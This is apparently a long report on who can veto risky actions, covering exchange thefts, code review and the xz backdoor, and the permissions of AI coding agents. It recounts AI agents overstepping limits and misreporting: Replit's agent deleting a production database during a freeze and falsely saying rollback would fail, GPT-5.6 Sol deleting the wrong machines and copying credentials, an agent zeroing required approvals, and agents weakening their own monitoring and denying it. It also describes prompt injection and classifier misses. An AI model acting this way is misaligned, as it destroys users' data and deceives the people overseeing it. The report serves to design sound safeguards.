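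Someone also has to check the pending transactions. Bybit's staff noticed the theft because the money was gone, but during a delay it would still have been there, so they would have needed a separate program to read pending transactions from the blockchain and warn them of any change to the rules.

Letting any signer cancel also gives a lot of power to anyone who steals one key. The thief could cancel every transaction, including the one that removes the stolen key, and demand a ransom. A designer could let five of the six signers remove a key over its holder's objection, after a longer wait. That would allow a refusal to be overridden, but only if all the other signers agreed, and the objecting signer could see the attempt before it took effect.

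### Spending limits

A spending limit makes a theft smaller. If a wallet could release at most $50 million a day, thieves would need a month to take $1.5 billion, and somebody would surely notice before then. But the limit can also block legitimate withdrawals when an exchange has to pay out more than usual. If that happened during a panic, it would make the panic worse.

A limit alone would not have saved Bybit, because the transaction its staff signed replaced the program that would have enforced the limit. The people a limit restrains must not be able to change it, or at least not without a delay. Since 2021 Safe has let customers attach a "guard", a second program that can reject a transaction even when enough people have signed it. Bybit's wallet ran an older version that did not support guards. A badly written guard can also reject every transaction and lock the owners out of their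 money.

Dividing the money among several wallets is a cruder limit and needs no new software. It works best if the wallets have different signers and websites, which means more staff and transfers. Exchanges rarely publish their internal limits, so it is hard to say how many have tightened them since the theft.

### Binance in October 2026

According to Binance's *Security Incident Update*, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026, and the exchange found no evidence that they had stolen a private key. They used an engineer's stolen credential to install their own program in the service that sends withdrawals, and Binance's wallets then paid out as if the requests were genuine. It is not clear from the accounts published so far whether a second employee had to approve the new program or the withdrawals. Some wallets split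 a key among several computers, but whether separate people must also approve depends on how the owner sets the wallet up, according to The Block. Nine days before the theft, the attackers had used one engineer's infected computer and a hijacked internal AI tool to take over the computers of two colleagues, one of whom had the credential, according to Muncaster (2026), *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. That account does not describe the tool's permissions or suggest that the tool approved any withdrawals. Once Binance knew of the theft, it suspended withdrawals, but this did not block every route, and it had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

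## Software releases: code review, build systems and the xz backdoor

The thieves who robbed Binance used one engineer's credential to install their own program in a live service. Many software companies try to prevent this by requiring someone other than the author to review code before it is used. But a review protects users only if the code that runs is the code the reviewer read, and someone can change the code at several points between review and use.

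### From a proposed change to a running program

A typical release goes through six steps:

1. A programmer edits a copy of the code and proposes the change. GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, calls this proposal a pull request.
2. A reviewer reads the differences between the old code and the new, then approves the change or asks for more work.
3. Someone merges the change into the main branch, the version of the code from which the project makes its releases. The main branch sits in the repository, a shared store of the code and its history.
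4. A build system turns the code into a package that computers can run.
5. A person or program signs the package with a private key, so that users can check where it came from.
6. A deployment program installs the package on the company's servers, or users download it.

| Step | Who could put unreviewed code into use |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | An author who adds code after the reviewer has approved |
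| Review | A reviewer who approves without reading, or anyone who can dismiss a refusal |
| Merge | An administrator who is exempt from the rules |
| Build | Whoever controls the build system |
| Signing | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Deployment | Any person or program with access to the production servers |

Attackers have used several of these routes, and SLSA, an industry standard for protecting software from tampering on its way to users, lists some of the cases. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency trading service, added code that diverted funds to the contractor. At SolarWinds, attackers broke into the build system and inserted malicious code during each build. At Codecov, attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the company's software. Reviewing the source code would not have caught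 the SolarWinds or Codecov attacks, because the malicious code was not in the repository.

### The xz backdoor

xz Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and most versions of Linux include it. For years a Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone, as an unpaid hobby.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, useful improvements. The following spring, several people with almost no other presence online complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. By January 2023 Tan could merge changes without anyone's approval, and in March Tan first published a release. Many investigators suspect that Tan and the people who complained were working together,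 but nobody has publicly identified any of them.

In February and March 2024, Tan published two versions of xz containing a backdoor, hidden code that would have let its makers take control of affected servers.

Anyone could read the xz repository, but many Linux distributions built xz from an archive that the maintainer had prepared and uploaded separately. Maintainers normally add generated files to such archives to make building easier, so a difference from the repository did not look suspicious. The backdoor depended on an altered file that was in Tan's archives but never in the repository. Tan had also signed the archives with a key that the project accepted, so checking the signature would not have exposed the altered file.

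Before Tan joined xz as a maintainer, only Collin could release unreviewed code. Afterwards either of them could, because releases still did not need a second person's approval. Tan could write a change, merge it, build the archive, sign it and publish it without asking anyone.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor by accident. He was measuring performance on a computer running a test edition of Debian, a version of Linux, when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He remembered some odd error messages that had appeared after an xz update, investigated, and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first bad release. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test and early-release editions of Linux, not the stable ones that most servers run.

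Freund had no role in xz and could not have refused the release. He noticed the backdoor because he was measuring a running program that contained the code Tan had published, which differed from the code people could read in the repository. He later wrote that finding it had taken a lot of coincidences.

### Protected branches

GitHub lets a project protect its main branch by requiring a set number of approvals before anyone can merge a change. GitHub's *About protected branches* shows that several important restrictions are optional.

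| Question | Without the stricter setting | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules bind administrators? | No | Yes |
| Does an approval still count after the code changes? | Yes | No |
| Who can dismiss a refusal when the reviewer is unavailable? | Anyone who can write to the repository | Only chosen people or teams |
| Who can report that an automatic test has passed? | Any person or program that can write to the repository | Only one chosen program |

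Under the looser settings, a reviewer who requests changes has no veto, because a colleague can dismiss her review. The pull request records the dismissal, but if she is on holiday, the code may have been in use for a week by the time she returns.

Approvals that survive later edits are a more obvious weakness, because an author can get a harmless change approved, add something harmful and merge both. GitHub recommends that projects worried about this dismiss old approvals. It also offers a compromise for long reviews with many reviewers, in which old approvals stand but someone other than the last person to add code must approve the result.

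Even with every strict setting on, an administrator who can edit the rules can lower the number of required approvals to zero, merge a change and restore the number. One person can therefore still override the veto, and others will notice only if someone else reads the log of settings changes.

### What SLSA requires

The current version of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), 1.2, has one set of levels for how a project builds its packages and another for how it manages its source code.

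The three build levels cover provenance, a record of which source code and build process produced a package. Level 1 requires the record to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign it, and level 3 requires that service to be secure enough that its users cannot forge the record. A company can then refuse any package whose record does not lead back to the official repository.

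If Linux distributions had required proof that xz's release archive was built from its public repository, Tan could not have passed off a hand-made archive as an ordinary build. Tan could still have added the archive's extra file to the repository, but that would have been riskier because strangers could have read it there, although few were looking.

The four source levels begin with keeping the code in a version control system and end, at level 4, with two-party review. SLSA's *Source* requires two or more "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the person who submits the change and one reviewer, or two reviewers. Three further conditions deal with problems that earlier cases in banking and cryptocurrency also had:

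- The approvals must cover the final version, including any edits made during the review.
- An approval for one branch does not carry over to another.
- The system must show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do, which Bybit's signers never saw.

SLSA also makes it harder to switch a rule off briefly without anyone noticing. A project that claims to enforce a rule must record the point from which it has enforced it continuously. If someone merges a change while the rule is off, the project must restart the record from a later version. The administrator who lowers the number of required approvals for a minute can still merge her change, but customers who check the record could see the gap.

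Level 4 raises the number of people needed to override the veto from one to two, provided that the two accounts belong to different people. Whoever was behind Jia Tan may also have invented the people who complained to Collin, and could perhaps have invented a second reviewer. Volunteer projects, unlike companies, often have only a name and an email address to identify a contributor. Many also have just one active maintainer, so they cannot reach level 4.

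A package's level does not cover the packages it depends on. A company could review every line its own staff write and still install a backdoored version of xz.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Provenance is useful only if something checks it before the code runs. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the company does this with a system of the same name (BAB). Borg is the software that decides which programs run on Google's servers.

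At least one engineer other than the author must approve most changes to Google's code. A build system isolated from the employees who use it then produces the program, along with a signed certificate of its sources. When an employee tries to run the program on Borg, Google's system for running programs across its data centers, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks it against the policy for that service. By default, the code and its settings must come from the official repository, and Google must be able to trace the program back to code that people can read. If the program passes, Borg gives it the credentials it needs to reach other services and their data. Borg does not start a program that fails, even if the employee is otherwise allowed to run programs there.

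The engineer in the first section's invented company set a timer to ship unapproved versions. That would be hard to do at Google, because the timer would count as a setting, which a colleague would have to review. Changing the policy itself also requires a review.

In an emergency such as an outage, a developer can set a flag that skips BAB's check, but has to give a reason. BAB logs the reason with a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the team that owns the service and Google's central security team. The developer therefore has to justify the override to people outside her own team, even if her team would ignore it. BAB also checks running programs at least once a day and tells the owners about any that break the current policy, including those started with the override. The owners decide what to do, so harmful code could keep running for some time after the alert.

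Other exceptions are less visible. Services that do not handle sensitive data can have a looser policy or none, and a few others have approved exemptions. Google also uses "alternative controls", which it does not describe, for some work that does not suit human review before deployment, including repeated small machine learning experiments. An AI company that copied BAB would have to decide early whether its experiments fell under that exception.

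Google's Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) might not have kept out the xz backdoor. When Google imports outside code, it checks that the change is appropriate, for instance that it is the latest version, but it often cannot apply the same review to every change the outside developers made. In March 2024, the latest version of xz contained the backdoor.

### When an AI agent writes the change

All these rules assume that an account belongs to a person, but GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, can now write a change and open the pull request itself. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot for a change can approve it, but that approval does not count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve it too. GitHub in effect treats the person who gave the instruction as an author, which is sensible because that person is likely to share any misunderstanding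 in the instruction.

SLSA's answer is slightly different because it defines a trusted person as a human, so Copilot cannot be one of the two it requires. If Copilot submits the change, two people must review it, and the person who instructed Copilot can apparently be one of them. SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review, but only if no person acting alone can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI agent that writes whatever one employee asks for fits that description badly.

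GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that the AI's approval can count towards the number required to merge a change. The feature is a preview and is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new code cancels the approval. In a repository that requires one approval, turning the feature on lets an employee write and merge a change that no other person has seen.

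Copilot also takes its review instructions from the branch under review, not from the main branch. GitHub does this so that people can test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets the author of a change rewrite Copilot's instructions in the same pull request. An administrator could probably close this gap by excluding the instruction files from the files Copilot may approve.

Anthropic's competing tool takes its policy from the main branch, which avoids this problem. The company launched it in November 2026 as part of a product called Claude Ship, which Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, presents as a response to AI agents writing code faster than teams can review it. A project can use the tool to demand two people for billing code, for example, and fewer for routine files. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* is frank about the ways in which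 a change can still get through without human review:

- The tool blocks a merge only if the project has made it a required check on GitHub.
- The author can count as one of the required people, so a policy that asks for one person may not require a reviewer.
- If the policy asks for nobody, a change written by a program can merge without any person having looked at it.
- Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because approving does not start a review unless the policy makes it depend on one.

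Rules about which AI accounts may approve changes do not help when an AI uses a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this happening at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. He ran many AI agents in parallel, mostly through his own GitHub account. From 3 to 16 October 2026, people and agents merged 263 changes into the main branch, all with an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In at least 57 of those cases, an agent had also helped to write the change.

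GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead, so an auditor would have seen a working two-person rule. Manji had decided some himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which were which.

The same account could edit the branch protection rules. On 29 September one of the agents ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the number ten seconds later.

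Manji's figures come from his own company of three engineers, so they are weak evidence of how common this is. His remedies would work anywhere, though. He recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals, and preventing agents from changing the rules. GitHub already supports a version of this, since a project can list the people who own each file and require one of them to approve changes to it.

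### How often AI reviewers miss defects

The case for letting AI approve code changes is that people cannot review them fast enough. Manji notes that Anthropic reports merging more than 30,000 changes a day. Reviewers at his start-up gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days they approved anything. At that pace, reviewing Anthropic's changes would take about 4,600 people a day. If a company required human approval for every change at that volume, many approvals would probably come from people who had not read the code.

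The case against AI reviewers is that they have missed most bugs when tested. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI review systems on 174 real changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a bug that someone later fixed. The best two systems, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs, and 46% and 49% of the most serious ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.

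78% of Gemini's comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments in daily use would think it was a good reviewer and could easily miss its low score. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not decide what to merge.

These figures probably understate what the best systems can do now. GPT-5.2 was almost a year old when the paper appeared, and the detection rate didn't count other real bugs that reviewers found. The paper also has no score for human reviewers on the same changes, so it cannot show that people would have done better. All the bugs were accidental, so the detection rates may overstate how often reviewers would catch malicious code that an attacker like Tan hides on purpose.

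When a code review runs to several rounds, a defect may appear only when the author revises the code. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested AI models on such reviews and found that two existing review tools consistently missed many of the defects. The risk of introducing defects during revision is another reason to cancel approvals when the code changes, although a fresh AI review may not catch them.

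Newer models sometimes find a defect and approve the change anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At its high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A person reading the comments might have stopped those 16 patches, but a pipeline that reads only the verdict would have merged them. The models also rejected correct patches 27 times, though in 18 of those cases they pointed to a real defect that the official fix shared.

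An engineer at Manji's start-up approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should withhold approval until the author meets it.

### Whether a second model helps

Two AI reviewers that each find a third of the defects would together find 56% of them if their errors were independent. They would find only 43% if their errors were as correlated as those of the strong AI judges that Hossain and colleagues tested (a correlation of 0.56). Those judges were comparing answers, not looking for bugs, so the figure for code could be higher or lower.

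The findings in the first section are mixed on whether choosing the second model from another developer helps. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. If that is also true of code, a model would be lenient when reviewing changes written by itself or a closely related model. Using a different model to review is an easy precaution, but I would not count it as a fully independent check.

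Human programmers share blind spots too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases and found that several versions failed on the same case far more often than chance would predict. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students got them wrong in similar ways.

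Checks that use a different kind of evidence are more likely to catch what reviewers miss when they read a change. Both engineers who answered Manji's questions said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. One of them found a test that failed in three out of five runs on their own computer, although the automatic check had passed. Freund found the xz backdoor in much the same way, by timing a login.

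GitHub announced in November (*Copilot code review*, 2026) that the more thorough of its two review settings now uses three reviewer models and a fourth that combines their findings. It did not name the models or publish how often all three miss the same defect. A company could measure this itself by giving the models old changes with known bugs and counting the bugs that all three miss.

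## AI agents: permissions, approval prompts and the Replit database deletion

Code review protects a live system only from changes that go through review, and an AI agent with a password to the system can change it directly. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's production database, which held his app's live data, after he had told it to change nothing.

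The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. He had spent nine days building an app with the agent and declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything. By SaaStr's account, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway. After some database queries returned no results, it ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

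The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). The app was only a demonstration, but its data was real, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked. The model generated this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

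The freeze existed only as text in Lemkin's conversation with the agent. Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so the access that let the agent edit test data also let it delete live data. The agent could therefore override the freeze by itself. SaaStr concluded that enforcing a freeze on Replit was "simply impossible" at the time.

Lemkin also relied on the agent to report the damage. SaaStr reports that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, and that its false answer about rollback nearly prevented the recovery. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature. Barings had made a similar mistake when it let Leeson answer the exchange's questions about his own account. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent that reported a loss like this.

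### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode that lets customers plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production one. It reads production data through a read-only copy. The commands that deleted Lemkin's records would now destroy only test data. If a person deletes a whole production database by mistake, Replit can restore it within seven days.

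The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it deletes a column from the development database, Replit will delete the same column from production when the customer next publishes the app. First, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the customer try them on a copy, and waits for approval. Replit's publishing software produces these warnings, so the customer does not have to rely on the agent's description of what a change will do. But the customer does have to read them, because if a column was only renamed and the customer doesn't confirm this, Replit deletes the data in it.

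Customers may not realize that rolling a project back does not restore the production database, which needs a separate procedure. The restriction also applies to the database that Replit manages, so a customer who stores the password to another live database in the project may be giving the agent access to it.

Lemkin had asked for a freeze on code as well as data. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would truly enforce one.

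### Instructions and permissions

An AI model receives its instructions as text, along with files, web pages and error messages, and bases its next command on all of them. Telling it not to delete anything makes a deletion less likely, but nobody can predict by how much. If the agent's database account is read-only, the database will reject every deletion from that account, whatever the model has read. The customer's refusal is then a veto, provided that the agent cannot change the account's permissions or gain access to another one that allows deletions.

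Many developers control which tools an agent has but not what it does with them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and one from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose the agent's tools, but none checked by default whether a particular call was allowed, such as a refund of a given amount to a given account. LangChain lets developers attach code that observes each call, but by default that code's result cannot block the call.

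In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic had a simulated agent ask to switch a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's standard process made the switch. ScopeGate, a checking program Mellafe Zuvic wrote, rejected the same request because the account was not on the operator's approved list.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 disguised requests in one test, but an earlier version had a flaw. It rejected payments above a limit, but let a payment through if the amount was the special value computers use for "not a number", because that value did not register as above the limit. The corrected line of code follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults by allowing a payment only if the amount is a number between zero and the limit.

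The list of approved accounts has to be stored somewhere the model cannot write to. Mellafe Zuvic extends this to anything a model wrote earlier, including a policy that an AI drafted and nobody checked, because whatever misled the model could also have corrupted the policy.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in July, describes several cases from inside the company. In one, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware). The model could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

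In another case, the user had asked the model to keep a job running. When the job could not read its files in cloud storage, the model searched a machine for hidden stored credentials, copied them to a second machine and restarted the job there. Nobody had authorised it to look for or move credentials.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness to finish the task and partly to assuming that an action is allowed unless clearly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than its predecessor. OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low but advises people to supervise the model on long coding tasks. After the release, users complained publicly about lost files and production data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that one of them, Shumer, had given the model full access to his computer.

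A company called PocketOS lost more than Lemkin did at first. The Blaze reported in spring 2026 that an agent had deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent had assumed, without checking, that a storage volume belonged to a test system. Its written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the rule it quoted afterwards was about git, the tool that tracks versions of code. Whoever wrote the rule had apparently not thought of storage volumes. The fail-safe default would have been to list what the agent was permitted to do and block everything else.

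According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had falsely denied doing so.

### Narrower permissions

The simplest protection is to give an agent credentials that cover only the current task. An agent that has to delete three machines can receive a credential that works only on those three. If the agent tries to delete a different machine, the cloud service rejects the command.

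Credentials should also expire. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the theft and reuse of credentials among the main threats to multi-agent systems. If a credential expires an hour after the task begins, a thief can do little with it after that. Expiry would not have helped Lemkin, because his agent was still using its access when it deleted the database.

An agent needs separate credentials for reading and writing because most of its work on a live system is looking things up. A read-only account can still leak data but cannot destroy it.

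A system can require a person's approval for dangerous acts that it still lets an agent perform. The request should come from the system that will carry out the act and go to a channel that the agent cannot operate, such as an app on the approver's phone. If the agent writes the request, the approver, like Bybit's signers, could be shown something other than what they are approving. If the agent can use the approver's account, as Manji's agents could, it can approve its own work.

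Each approval should cover a single run of one exact action. A request to "delete old machines" lets the agent decide which machines are old, so the request should name the machine, as in "delete machine 4471." The system should store the approved command, run only that command, and cancel the approval if the details change or time runs out. ScopeGate requires a unique key for risky calls so that an agent stuck in a loop cannot make the same payment twice.

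These measures would have helped to different degrees in the cases above.

| Measure | Replit's deletion | The wrong virtual machines | The copied credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to live systems | Would have stopped it | No use, because the task was to delete | No use, because the job only had to read |
| Credentials for named items only | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Useful only if no other credentials were in reach |
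| Credentials that expire | No use | No use | Useful if the stored ones had expired |
| A person approves each deletion | Useful if Lemkin refused | Useful if the user noticed the wrong names | No use, because nobody deleted anything |

The last column shows why narrowing one credential is not enough. An agent on an engineer's computer can often reach everything the engineer has ever logged in to. A company can run the agent on a separate machine with nothing else on it, or keep the credentials in a gateway, a program that checks the agent's requests and passes on only the permitted ones. The gateway works only if every route to the live system goes through it.

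Logs help people notice what the permissions did not prevent. To help investigators, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that companies keep records of an agent's activity and tools. The agent should not be able to edit these records.

### The confused deputy

Sometimes an agent stays within its permissions but uses them for someone who lacks them. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, a name the programmer Norm Hardy gave it in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code so a computer can run it. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept statistics. Users could tell it where to save some of its output, and one user chose a file in that folder that held the company's billing records. The compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to change the file, even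 though the user didn't.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a present-day example in which an employee asks an office agent for everyone's salary. She isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent answers, it uses its own permissions to give her data she couldn't get with hers.

The remedy is to let the agent do only what both it and the person asking are allowed to do. The agent has access to the salary database but the employee does not, so the agent cannot open it for her.

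This rule does not help when the instruction comes from someone other than the user. Suppose a shop's agent reads customers' emails and issues refunds for the manager. A stranger sends an email that says "refund £900 to the account below". The manager and the agent are both allowed to issue such a refund, so it falls within the overlap of their permissions. Security researchers call a planted instruction like this a prompt injection. It works because the model receives the manager's instructions and the stranger's email as the same kind of input, text.

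*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, therefore calls for two records at every tool call. One traces who passed which permissions to whom, and the other traces where the content behind the request came from. The shop's system could then hold any refund whose account number appeared only in an email from outside.

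Models vary widely in how often they follow planted instructions. In a test of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, cheaper models attempted the unauthorised act in 60% of trials on average, and developers' flagship models in 19%, though one flagship never did. A company that uses a cheaper model for routine emails may therefore need stricter permissions.

### Passing permissions to another agent

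Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally do not train models to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. An agent without permission to do something can therefore ask an agent that has permission to do it.

One safeguard is to let agents pass on only permissions they already have. If the shop's agent may read every order and refund up to £50, it can give a helper permission to read order 1842 for five minutes. The helper can then pass on that permission or a narrower one. After several handovers, the last agent can do only what everyone earlier in the chain was also allowed to do, including the person who set the task.

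*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) bases such a rule on macaroons, credentials that enforce it cryptographically. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions and a signature. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new signature from the old one and the text of the restriction, then hands over only the new signature. The recipient cannot recover the old signature, so she can add restrictions but not remove any.

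Restricting an agent's permissions can't prevent every leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if an agent may send messages to a place outsiders can see, no check can prevent a leak unless it considers what information the messages contain and how much of it. The shop's agent has to be able to email customers, and any of those emails could include another customer's address, so a person or program must inspect the contents.

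A limit on the size of each action doesn't limit the total, so an agent with a £50 refund limit could still issue a thousand refunds of £50 each. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on such totals among the main unsolved gaps in current systems. A daily cap on refunds would be a crude solution, with the same drawbacks as a spending limit on a cryptocurrency wallet.

A refusal also has to reach agents that are already working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "orphaned instances", helpers that keep running after someone has shut down the agent that started them. If a manager declares a freeze at noon, a system that checks permissions only at the start of each task would let helpers that started in the morning keep working. The system has to check permissions at every action or be able to interrupt the helpers.

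### How often people approve, and what they miss

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that people had stopped reading them.

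An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user, so real users may do somewhat better.

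About 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a second AI model to check each risky action. This classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It also does not read the web pages and files that the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to user approval prompts.

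| Test of the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | Missed 11% |
| 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic ran or commissioned all these tests of its own product. An outside test used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and found that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

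The experiment with testers also suggests that a person adds little to the classifier. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of those, so using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so they were more likely to miss a command that the classifier had also missed.

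In most of the real cases it missed, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The agent and then the classifier read too much into the same words, so an ambiguous instruction can make both fail (a common cause failure). The risk increases when one agent instructs another, because the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's request.

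### Which acts need a person's approval

The usual objection to approval requests is that they make agents useless, because someone who has to approve every command might as well type the commands herself. If she stops reading the requests, the company records human approval for actions that no human considered. The evidence from Claude Code largely supports this objection. Gusto, a payroll software company, told Anthropic that it had adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass the checks altogether.

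The usual reply is that an agent should have to stop for approval only before irreversible acts. It can edit a draft without asking, because its owner can restore the original. The owner then gets fewer requests, and she is more likely to read three a day than three hundred. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. They are at least reading the plans, though they may reject them because they dislike the design, not because they spot a danger.

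Sorting the requests with a classifier could make human review more efficient. Suppose, as a rough example, that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and that the classifier misses 17% of those and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. It would block about 48 actions, eight of them dangerous. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would find a danger in one of every six, compared with one in every thousand if they reviewed every action. But about two dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them, so the agent should not have permission to do anything that could destroy a company's only copy of its data.

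The reply also assumes that somebody can tell which acts are irreversible. PocketOS's agent acted on the false assumption that it was deleting a test volume. Sending code to a shared repository is routine unless the repository is public, in which case the code is permanently leaked, so Anthropic's classifier now checks the destination first. The system should therefore base its decision on facts it looks up, rather than on the agent's description of what it is doing. If it can't establish whether an act is reversible, it should treat the act as irreversible, even though this will cause some unnecessary requests.

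Companies can also make more of an agent's actions reversible. Delaying a deletion by seven days gives people time to object, much as a delay on a cryptocurrency wallet does. Backups under a separate account survive even if an agent deletes everything it can access. With both safeguards in place, a company could let an agent delete files without asking, but still require approval for payments, messages to outsiders and changes to live systems. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems even when auto mode is on.

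An agent working at night would have to wait until morning for approval of such a change. It can prepare the rest of the work in the meantime. Agents already do this at the self-driving company Nuro, where engineers arrive to find code changes ready for review.

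## AI companies: who can stop a model release and who can replace them

Long before anyone gives an AI agent its permissions, the company that trains the model decides who can access its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and whether to release the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

A bad release is easier to undo than a theft of model weights. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can withdraw the model within hours, so someone who learns of a bad release a day late can still limit the damage, though withdrawal does not repair harm users have already done. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so a veto has to take effect before anyone copies them.

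### Two people for access to the weights

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which companies still use as a benchmark. It describes 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, and one at level 4 can probably stop most operations by the leading state hackers. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping the weights in a few closely watched places and giving fewer people access to them.

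OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to storage containing its weights required approval from several people and expired after a set time. That October Anthropic published a similar plan, under which a request works roughly like this:

1. An employee asks for temporary access and gives a reason.
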